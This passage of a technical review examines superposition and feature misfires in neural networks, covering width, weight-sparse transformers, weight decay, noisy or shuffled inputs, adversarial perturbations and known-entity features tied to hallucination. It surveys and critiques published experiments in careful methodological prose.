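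They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that produces the model's output scores. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell at nearly the same rate, with an exponent of 0.91. The comparison uses existing models, which also differ in depth, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width.

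Liu and colleagues measured overlap and loss but not misfires. The effect on misfires could be much larger than the effect on overlap, or there could be no improvement, depending on what the model does with the extra dimensions. The earlier calculation with random directions and a threshold of 0.5 gives these results:

| Dimensions | Features stored | Features present | Expected misfires per input |
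|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 100 | 69 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 8,192 | 200,000 | 200 | 137 |

Doubling the width halves the average squared overlap in both wider networks. If the model stores the same features as before, misfires almost disappear. If it instead stores twice as many features and twice as many are present at once, the share of firings that are wrong stays the same. The measurements on language models don't show which case is more realistic, because they cover only the tokens in the vocabulary, whose number doesn't grow with the width. Nobody knows how many features the intermediate layers contain.

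Widening a network also requires many more parameters. In the models from the Chinchilla scaling study, the number of parameters grew roughly as $m^{2.52}$, where $m$ is the width, so doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters.

Liu and colleagues expect width to matter less in models with more than 70 billion parameters. Developers have enlarged such models mainly by adding layers, so the loss should depend more on how well the layers process information and less on how crowded the representation is. This is no reason to expect less overlap if the width stays the same. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition, because toy networks of the same width had lower loss when they had more of it. A developer who follows this advice might get a better model for the same money but make its individual features less reliable.

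### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach allows each neuron only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that about a quarter were nonzero wherever the model reads or writes them.

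To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could perform it while every other neuron and channel was held at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

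With the total number of parameters fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both circuit size and capability. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones.

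#### Misfires that remain in sparse models

Gao and colleagues also checked what some parts of the circuits respond to, which is more direct evidence about misfires than circuit size. The circuit for quotation marks contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. Across all the training text, only some of this circuit's components responded to exactly one thing. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also had other functions, though less than in ordinary models.

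Another circuit shows how a feature can misfire without interference. It decides whether a list in the code is nested inside another list, which determines how many closing brackets the model should write. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head fires if the average is high enough. The following invented numbers use a threshold of 0.03:

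| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | Correctly silent |
| Nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | Fires correctly |
| Simple list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | Misfires |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | Misses |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two errors, then produced both in the model. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a simple list as if it were nested, and a long nested list made it write too few closing brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The model uses an average instead of counting brackets properly, so separating the features' directions would not remove these errors.

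Setting most of a model's weights to zero guarantees few direct connections, but the procedure keeps the largest weights whether or not they help. The post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* claims that this ensures a model has no interference weights, which seems too strong. In the tiny language model of Turner and colleagues, size was a poor guide to which virtual weights mattered, although that model was not trained with most of its weights set to zero.

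*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested four models: one of the sparse models from Gao and colleagues, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on children's stories, and Pythia-70M. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained one by one, unlike in the ordinary models. This suggests that sparse models have fewer senseless connections, but it does not measure how often their features misfire.

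#### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. Drori tested this in the 2026 post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using new sparse models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, and some of them did on a third, so the main result mostly held up. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model did not have.

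In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, in sentences where neither word makes sense. The search found one with about 30 components and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10. A comment on the post explains that because the search chooses which components to remove, it can get this result by removing several important ones whose effects cancel out in the right way.

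Another task used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it was not relying on the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on these same-gender sentences.

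Components also changed meaning when the rest of the model was removed. One distinguished questions from other sentences in the circuit, but not in the full model. A researcher who labeled it "question" in the full model would record many misfires, even though the component had never detected questions there. To count misfires correctly, researchers need to read activations from the full model, as Gao and colleagues did when they checked their components on all the training text.

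Drori set removed components to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had around 100 components for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism also applies to the search for circuits, and Drori says it has little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

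### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, that number is 0.9999, so a weight that receives no gradient from the loss halves about every 6,900 steps. Weight decay adds almost no computation to training.

The best-known example of weight decay removing unused structure is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorised the training sums, then slowly developed a general method alongside the memorised answers. Once the general method worked, the memorised answers no longer reduced the loss much, and weight decay removed them in what the researchers called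 the clean-up phase. They tracked the network's loss and its internal algorithm, but did not count how often features fired on the wrong inputs.

Interference weights such as the one from "IN" to "utions" are harder to remove because they share their parameters with useful virtual weights, but weight decay can remove an entire feature. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control superposition in toy networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. Training counteracts the decay of a feature's direction only on inputs that contain the feature, while weight decay shortens the direction at every step. With strong decay, the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rarer ones. With weak decay, it kept many more, and when the researchers reversed the decay to pull every direction towards length one, it kept nearly all of them. As with adversarial training,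 a network with strong decay has less overlap because it detects fewer features, and its loss was higher.

The features in those networks occurred independently of one another. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on real text, weight decay instead rearranged the features and encouraged overlap between the features for related words, such as "December" and "Christmas". Neither experiment measured how often features fired on the wrong inputs.

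The tiny language model with 331 million virtual weights would be a good place to test how weight decay affects misfires, since Turner and colleagues trained it without any. Researchers could retrain it with several decay settings, then compare the total harm from interference weights and how often matching features fire on the wrong tokens. They would also need to check how many features each version had lost, because a model can misfire less by detecting less.

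## Noise, scrambled inputs and adversarial perturbations

Most of the misfire rates and losses described so far come from inputs that resemble the training data. A model in use also receives blurred photographs, garbled text and images that someone has altered to cause errors. Training never balanced missed detections against misfires on such inputs, so we should expect a larger share of the firings on them to be wrong.

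### Thresholds that suit only familiar inputs

Training sets a feature's threshold using the combinations of features that occur in the training data. In the pentagon of five features, B misfires when A and C are both present, and a bias of −0.31 is good enough because A and C rarely occur together. B would misfire on every input of a new kind that always contained both. Training can't prevent misfires on combinations that never occur in the training data, because those combinations add nothing to the loss or its gradient.

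An unusual input can cause misfires by activating too many features at once. In the earlier calculation with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, increasing the number of features present from 100 to 200 raised expected misfires from 69 to about 1,180.

An input with no recognisable content can also cause misfires. Suppose it contains none of the 100,000 features but still produces activations of the usual length, which is about 10 when 100 unrelated features are present at strength 1. A random vector of that length gives each feature a readout with a standard deviation of 10/64, or 0.156. Interference on an ordinary input has the same standard deviation, so about 69 features again cross a threshold of 0.5. The ordinary input activates about 169 features, 59% of them correctly, while this one activates only the 69 or so that are wrong. The number of active features is therefore a poor guide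 to how many are wrong.

The layers of real networks strengthen some patterns and suppress others, so these networks don't turn noise into random vectors. Only experiments can therefore show which features noise activates.

### A vision model's response to noise

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, gave pure noise to a version of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They generated 1.3 million images in which every pixel was random and trained a separate SAE on the activations from each of the model's 12 layers. Each SAE had 49,152 features to describe 768 numbers. To find out what these features represented, the researchers showed the model 50,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet and collected the 16 that activated each feature most. They applied two tests to a random sample of the features:

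- **Purity:** the labels of the 16 photographs must have similar meanings. The researchers compared CLIP's encodings of the labels and required an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
- **Steerability:** adding the feature's direction to the activations must change CLIP's label for 32 out of 32 unrelated photographs. The new label must be the most common one among the feature's top photographs.

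From noise alone, the SAEs learned many features that passed the purity test and a smaller number that passed the steering test, mostly in the early and middle layers. Features in the early layers responded to textures and repeating patterns. Layer 6 had features for furry dogs and cheeseburgers, layer 11 had one for sharks, and layer 12 had one for elephants.

The SAE uses these features to rebuild the activations that noise produces, so they must fire on at least some noise. But both tests concern photographs, so they don't show how strongly noise activates the elephant feature or whether later layers use the signal. CLIP's training also gives similar activations to images with similar captions, so the photographs that score highest along even a random direction might resemble each other. If random directions passed the purity test as often as the SAE's features, the test would show only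 that CLIP arranges photographs by meaning.

Suresh and colleagues report no control with an untrained model. This control matters because Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random networks can have features that score well for interpretability. In an untrained vision model, the top photographs for a feature might share a colour or texture and so have similar labels by accident. One of the layer 3 features that Suresh and colleagues describe, for example, responds to birds on a background of water. Their steering test is stronger evidence because it changes what the model outputs. However, the researchers searched for a strength at which steering worked, and noise may never activate the feature that strongly.

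Suresh and colleagues also trained two sets of SAEs on noise, with different random initializations, and compared the concepts each set found. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. They interpret the drop as the model exploring a wider range of concepts in its middle layers. But the model's weights were fixed and only the SAEs differed, so the low overlap is more direct evidence that the SAEs are unstable in those layers than that the model explores more concepts there.

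### Shuffled photographs and text

For their next experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs in the usual way, on CLIP's responses to ordinary photographs and on the responses of Pythia-160M, a small language model, to educational web pages. They then cut the photographs into square pieces, cut the text into runs of consecutive words, and shuffled the pieces. They compared the average number of active features before and after shuffling. The increase was largest in layer 6 of the image model and layer 9 of the language model:

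| Input | Active features | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 966.4 | |
| Pieces 112 pixels wide | 974.2 | 7.8 |
| Pieces 56 pixels wide | 987.5 | 21.1 |
| Pieces 28 pixels wide | 1,004.3 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary text | 67.6 | |
| Runs of 30 words | 71.4 | 3.9 |
| Runs of 10 words | 80.2 | 12.7 |
| Runs of 6 words | 91.5 | 23.9 |
| Runs of 2 words | 130.4 | 62.8 |
| Single words | 149.0 | 81.5 |

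The increase for photographs is only 4%, and no other layer of the image model gained more than 8 features. This SAE also uses about 966 active features to represent 768 numbers, so it is hardly sparse, and we learn little from any one feature being active. Some of the extra firings may also be correct. The model divides a photograph into squares 32 pixels wide, so when the pieces are 28 pixels wide, every square contains a seam between unrelated pieces, and a feature that detects edges should respond to it.

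The effect was much larger for text, where the number of active features more than doubled. The count barely changed in the first three layers but rose from 31.6 to 85.7 in layer 11. This difference is plausible because the first three layers depend mostly on individual tokens, which shuffling single words leaves largely intact.

These extra features could be misfires in the model's own activations, caused by interference. But they could also come from the SAE, whose encoder learned its thresholds from activations on ordinary text. If shuffling makes the activation vectors longer or turns them in unfamiliar directions, SAE features can cross their thresholds even when the model has no matching signal.

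Many of the extra firings may be reasonable. In a sentence about interest rates, the context shows what "bank" means. In shuffled text it often doesn't, so a model that keeps both meanings active may be representing real uncertainty. Suresh and colleagues counted the active features without checking whether each one fit the input, so their experiment doesn't measure precision.

Further controls could separate these explanations. If an SAE trained on both ordinary and shuffled text used no more features for the shuffled text than for the ordinary text, the original SAE would be the likely cause of the increase. Shuffling the input to an untrained Pythia would show how much of the increase depends on what the model learned.

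### Typos in a model that has never seen one

Testing a model on unfamiliar text is hard when its training data include much of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small version of GPT-2 on simple machine-written stories with essentially no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. Stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more SAE features in layer 6 than clean stories did, and the increase was almost proportional to the share of words with typos.

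This result agrees with the experiment on shuffled text, but it comes from the same five researchers and has the same weakness. The main experiment has no untrained model for comparison, and the SAE had been trained only on clean stories. The researchers also counted distinct features over a whole passage. A passage full of typos contains more different strings of letters, so it could correctly activate more features.

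They treat the extra features as a sign that the activations have moved outside the region the model learned. They combine unusual feature activity with the SAE's reconstruction error into a single score, which averages 528 on clean stories and 569 on the same stories with typos in half the words. The score can be a useful warning even if the features are wrong, because it only has to detect that something is unfamiliar. So we can't tell from a high score whether the model has activated spurious concepts or the SAE has described unfamiliar activations badly.

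The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model. Typos in 5% of the words lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 66.7% to 51.0%. More typos also activated more SAE features in layer 19. The typos caused both changes, so the correlation between them doesn't show that the extra features caused the wrong answers.

In a more direct test of this link, researchers fine-tuned Llama so that its SAE features on automatic speech transcripts, which contain many mistakes, became more like its features on clean text. The share of questions about the transcripts that it answered exactly rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but the share on clean text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than fewer misfires from transcription mistakes.

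### Invented content in summaries

A misfire matters most when it changes the output. Suresh and colleagues looked for this effect in hallucinations, as content that a model invents is commonly called. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google model, summarise 1,006 articles. A second model, HHEM-2.1, compared each summary with its article and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score measures whether the article supports the summary, so a true statement can count as a hallucination if the article doesn't contain it.

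The researchers tried to predict this score from the article alone. They took each SAE feature's highest activation anywhere in the article, then fitted a linear model that reduced all 16,384 values to four combinations. On articles held out from the fit, predictions from layer 11 features explained about 27% of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.271$) and fell on the correct side of the median 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from layer 18 predicted the scores no better than chance.

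Some articles are therefore predictably harder for Gemma to summarise faithfully, and its activations contain information about which ones. But these features, like those Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied, may predict errors without causing them. They may not be misfiring either, since they could be correctly tracking an article's subject or length. A longer article also gives each feature more chances to reach a high maximum.

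The method did less well on short answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, its AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.689 for the best existing method tested. This difference is smaller than the variation between test sets. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, it scored 0.539, well below that existing method's 0.664. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it did better than the alternatives but still scored close to 0.6.

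#### Suppressing ten features

Suresh and colleagues then chose the 10 features in layer 11 that mattered most to the prediction. They set these features to zero while Gemma processed each article, and added the SAE's reconstruction error back. For the 252 articles with the highest hallucination scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

The researchers picked out the worst summaries before intervening, so the fall in their scores may not be evidence of causation. A very high score is partly due to bad luck, so almost any change that makes Gemma write a different summary is likely to lower it. Suppose the average score over all articles is 0.5, and the scores of two slightly different summaries of the same article have a correlation of 0.5. The worst group's average would then be expected to fall from 0.91 to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.41$, or about 0.71, even if the change did nothing to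 prevent hallucination. Both values of 0.5 are invented to illustrate that the effect could be large enough to matter.

Suppressing 10 other active features on the same articles would show how much of the drop is specific to the chosen ones. Suresh and colleagues don't report this comparison, or how suppression affected the other three-quarters of the articles, where it might have made some summaries worse.

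Their examples also show that a lower, better score can have different causes. In one, the original summary invented a completion date for a review of care for older people in Wales, and the new summary left it out. In another, the original said only that a boy's story was a reminder to stay positive, while the new one described his illness. The researchers list the original's faults as vagueness and missing facts, so the score improved because the new summary was more informative, not because it removed an invented fact.

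The summarisation experiment also doesn't show that unusual inputs cause hallucinations by making features misfire. The articles were ordinary text, and the prediction depended on which features were active, not on how many. The researchers tested the number of features only in CLIP, where the count in layer 6 predicted, with an AUROC of 0.648, whether the model would mislabel a photograph. Shuffling the photographs made errors more common but no easier to predict, with an AUROC of 0.613.

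### How small interferences add up

Superposition may explain how an adversarial example can fool a model with a change too slight to mislead a person. Suppose a change to the input raises or lowers each feature $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the readout of an absent feature $j$ changes through interference by

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \delta_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

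On ordinary inputs, the terms of this sum have mixed signs and largely cancel. In an adversarial example, the changes have the same signs as the overlaps, so every term pushes the readout in the same direction. If the total size of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is limited to $\eta$, the largest possible effect is

$$\eta \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2}.$$

With 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps with any one feature add up to about 24.4, and the square root of that is 4.9. A change of size 0.1 can therefore raise the readout of an absent feature by 0.49, almost enough to reach a threshold of 0.5, while typically changing each of the other features by about 0.0003. By the same measure, an ordinary input with 100 features at full strength has a size of 10, so the change is 1% of the input's size. A random change of the same size would typically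 move the readout by less than 0.002.

If all the features were at right angles, the sum would be zero, and raising a feature's readout would require changing that feature itself. The calculation assumes that every feature can be changed independently, which is rarely possible by altering pixels. But real networks have many layers, and Gorton and Lewis point out that the features a perturbation wrongly activates in one layer can activate further features in the next, so the errors can grow.

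Gorton and Lewis also tested whether more superposition makes a network easier to fool. They trained 30 copies of their toy network on ordinary inputs, making the features rarer in each successive copy so that it stored more of them. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks based on the known overlaps. Under a more standard attack, vulnerability dipped among the networks that stored their features in opposite pairs. Based on the formula, this may be because each feature in such a network overlaps with only one other, which leaves little to add up.

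### Classifiers with too few dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the same idea to predict what adversarial perturbations will look like. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and must then identify the class with the most evidence. The researchers could calculate the true class after any change to the input, so they counted a perturbation as adversarial only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

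If $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads evidence for class $c$, a perturbation that efficiently moves the answer from class $s$ to class $t$ moves the activations roughly along $w_t - w_s$. The score of any other class $c$ then changes in proportion to

$$w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

For example, suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, with the directions of the first two at right angles. If the third direction lies halfway between them, moving an input from the first class toward the second leaves the third class's score unchanged. If the third direction lies halfway between the first and the opposite of the second, the same move greatly lowers that score. The number of classes and dimensions is the same in both cases, so the arrangement of the directions determines which other classes a perturbation affects.

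The perturbations that a standard search found closely matched the ones this theory predicts. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack fell as the classes became more crowded:

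| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

An independent replication in 2026 found the same trend, but some of its figures differed considerably. With three classes per dimension in two dimensions, its networks still classified 50% of the inputs correctly, compared with 31% in the original study, probably because they had trained longer. With two classes per dimension in five dimensions, the figure was 70.5% under a more thorough search for perturbations, compared with 87.2% in the original.

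Interference can also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts and varied the correlations between the evidence for different classes. When the classes were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When the correlations formed a cycle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

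The replication confirmed that shared arrangements help perturbations transfer. However, Stevinson and colleagues expected classes that often occur together to avoid overlapping, and in the replication these classes did so only when there were enough dimensions. When dimensions were scarce, they moved towards each other, much like "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues.

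#### Real images

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had between 2 and 10 dimensions. When a perturbation made a classifier label a truck as a car, it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. Across many perturbations, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The correlation also rose in classifiers without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay made their activations vary along fewer dimensions.

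Overlap in the last layer therefore helps determine what a perturbation does to the other classes. It doesn't seem to determine whether the classifier can be fooled:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that the vulnerability isn't simply a result of reduced capacity, since accuracy under attack stayed low while ordinary accuracy rose. But giving every class its own dimension offered almost no protection, unlike in the toy network. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, or the vulnerability may have another cause. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and accept that it isn't necessary.

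Evidence from inside larger image models is consistent with the interference account but indirect. Gorton and Lewis used their SAEs for ResNet18 to count active features on ordinary and altered photographs. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. As with shuffled text, the extra features could appear because the SAE was trained only on ordinary activations.

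Stevinson and colleagues partially checked for this problem in CLIP. They replaced the activations in one layer at a time with an SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. CLIP still misclassified at least 98% of the adversarially altered photographs in three of the four layers tested, and 89% in the fourth. The reconstructions therefore kept most of what made the perturbations work, though this doesn't show that the SAE's individual features were correct. Random noise left CLIP's labels correct for 98% of photographs, as we would expect if undirected changes mostly cancel out.

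### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas and others proposed a different explanation in 2019. They argued that photographs contain what they called non-robust features, which are patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. A classifier learns them because they improve its accuracy. For example, a faint texture that people never notice might be more common in photographs of cats. Adding this texture to a photograph of a dog would make the classifier label it "cat".

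Their best-known evidence, which Gorton and Lewis also discuss, comes from training on deliberately mislabelled images. Suppose we alter photographs of dogs until a classifier calls them cats, label them "cat", and train a new classifier on such images. The new classifier learns to recognise cats in unaltered photographs, so the alterations must contain something useful for identifying real cats. If they exploited only accidental overlaps in the first classifier, it would be hard to see what the second could have learned from them.

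Gorton and Lewis reply that the alterations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. The second classifier could then learn those useful features even though their effect on the first classifier came from interference. This is possible, but they offer it as an interpretation and don't test it. Stevinson and colleagues add that a fragile pattern may do harm only if the network stores it along a direction that overlaps with the directions that determine the class.

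The toy experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations because their data contain no hidden patterns. Every input is evidence for one known class, so the attack can exploit only interference. Networks trained on real photographs could have both weaknesses. The classifiers with ten dimensions for ten classes were as easy to fool as those with two dimensions, which fits the theory of non-robust features but also fits interference in earlier layers.

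The two explanations differ on whether an adversarial example makes a feature misfire. If the cause is interference, the cat feature truly misfires, because it responds to a signal from unrelated features. If the cause is a non-robust pattern, the feature correctly detects a texture common in photographs of cats. The firing is then wrong only by the label "cat", and the classifier's mistake is relying on the texture as a shortcut. Giving the features more room could prevent the interference, but the texture would still predict the class, so ordinary training would still reward the network for using it.

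## Known-entity features and invented answers

A misfiring feature can lead a language model to make a false statement. If the model recognises a person's name, it may answer a question about that person even though it never learned the answer. Researchers have traced this kind of hallucination in one commercial model and steered similar features in smaller open models. Nobody has established how many invented answers this mechanism explains, and later studies point to other causes.

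### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP neurons with a transcoder of 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows which features raise or lower the activation of others on the way to the output. The graph describes the transcoder, so they tested its main predictions by changing features in the original model.

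The researchers also asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". A sport usually follows those words, so a model trained to predict text tends to supply one. When they put the question in the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant, the model apologised and said it had no definitive record of such a sports figure, as fine-tuning had trained it to do.

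Here, features for sports raise the probability of naming a sport, but a group labelled "can't answer" raises the probability of an apology and has the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that fire on nearly any prompt in the conversational format, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names make a refusal more likely. These unfamiliar-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since the individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate them.

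Features specific to Michael Jordan activated features labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These inhibited the "can't answer" features, which were either off or weaker than they were for Batkin, and the model answered "Basketball".

### A familiar name without the fact

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors. Several of the "known answer" features from the earlier prompts were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none was active for Batson.

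The researchers changed these features to see whether they controlled the answers:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Raise the "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Josh Batson | Raise the "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Lower the "known answer" features substantially | Eventually refuses |
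| Michael Jordan | Lower the "known answer" features | Sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Raise the "unknown name" features | Does not refuse |

The following invented numbers show how a weak signal could be enough to make the model answer in Karpathy's case. The "can't answer" total is the sum of the three columns before it, with negative sums set to zero. The model answers if the push to answer is larger than this total.

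| Question about | Default | Unfamiliar name | Suppression | "Can't answer" total | Push to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| Andrej Karpathy | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 3 |

Removing the suppression for Karpathy would raise the total to 4, and the model would refuse. The suppression for Jordan could be much weaker without changing the answer.

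The features fire correctly on Karpathy if they are labelled "known entity", because the model does recognise him, but they misfire if they are labelled "known answer", because the model lacks the requested fact. They also misfire when judged by their role in the model, since they switch off a refusal that should have stayed on.

The error also resembles a shortcut, because a model that recognises a name can usually answer common questions about the person, so familiarity predicts whether it can answer. To separate the two, researchers could compare questions about famous people that the model can't answer with questions about obscure people that it can. The feature would fire on the famous people if it tracked familiarity, and on the obscure people if it tracked whether the model can answer.

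The interventions support the proposed circuit but don't show that it is complete. Raising the "unknown name" features should have made the model refuse the question about Jordan, but it didn't. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They chose their examples from the prompts where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model's answer about Karpathy's paper is the only naturally occurring hallucination they trace through this circuit.

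### Finding the features in open models

Lindsey and colleagues built on work by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, who had found related features in Gemma 2 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025). Ferrando and Obeso's team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

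They then recorded which SAE features fired on the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for known entities is

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f_{\text{known}}$ and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown entities on which it fires. For unknown entities, the sign is reversed. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature for which this was highest. They excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

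The best features fired almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities, and most were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the top known-entity feature fired on the correct versions. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features fired more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected.

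Two features with the same separation score can misfire at different rates. A known-entity feature with a score of 0.6 could fire on 60% of known entities and no unknown ones, or on all known entities and 40% of unknown ones. If there are equal numbers of known and unknown entities, its precision is 100% in the first case and 71% in the second.

The labels also don't show whether the model has the specific fact that a user asks for, which is what matters for Karpathy. An entity counts as known if the model has two facts about it, even if it lacks the requested one. A known-entity feature often can't take the request into account anyway, because the model processes text from left to right. In "LeBron James was born in", the model's activations at the name don't depend on the later words that show which fact comes next.

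#### Steering towards refusal and invention

The SAEs came from Gemma's base model, which isn't fine-tuned for conversation, but Ferrando and colleagues found that the same directions affected refusals in the chat version. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to Gemma 2 2B. When they added the unknown-entity direction, the model refused nearly all of them, for every type of entity. In one example, the same change also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

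Adding the known-entity direction comes closer to simulating the misfire. It led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to answer questions about, but it reduced refusals only slightly over the full set of questions. Refusals fell much further when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction.

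In this model, an inactive unknown-entity feature seems to matter more than an active known-entity feature. Some invented answers could therefore occur because the unknown-entity feature fails to fire on an unfamiliar name. A researcher who counted only misfires of the known-entity feature would miss these answers.

The steering was also much stronger than an ordinary firing. The added vector was about twice as long as the model's activations at that point. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

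The directions influence attention as well as whether the model answers or refuses. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the tokens of a name, and they attend more to the names of known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names. A misfire of the unknown-entity feature could therefore make it harder for the model to retrieve a fact it has learned.

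Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the model did not refuse. The best one in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.732. It responds to statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Like the features that predicted unfaithful summaries, it may track how hard the question is without affecting the answer.

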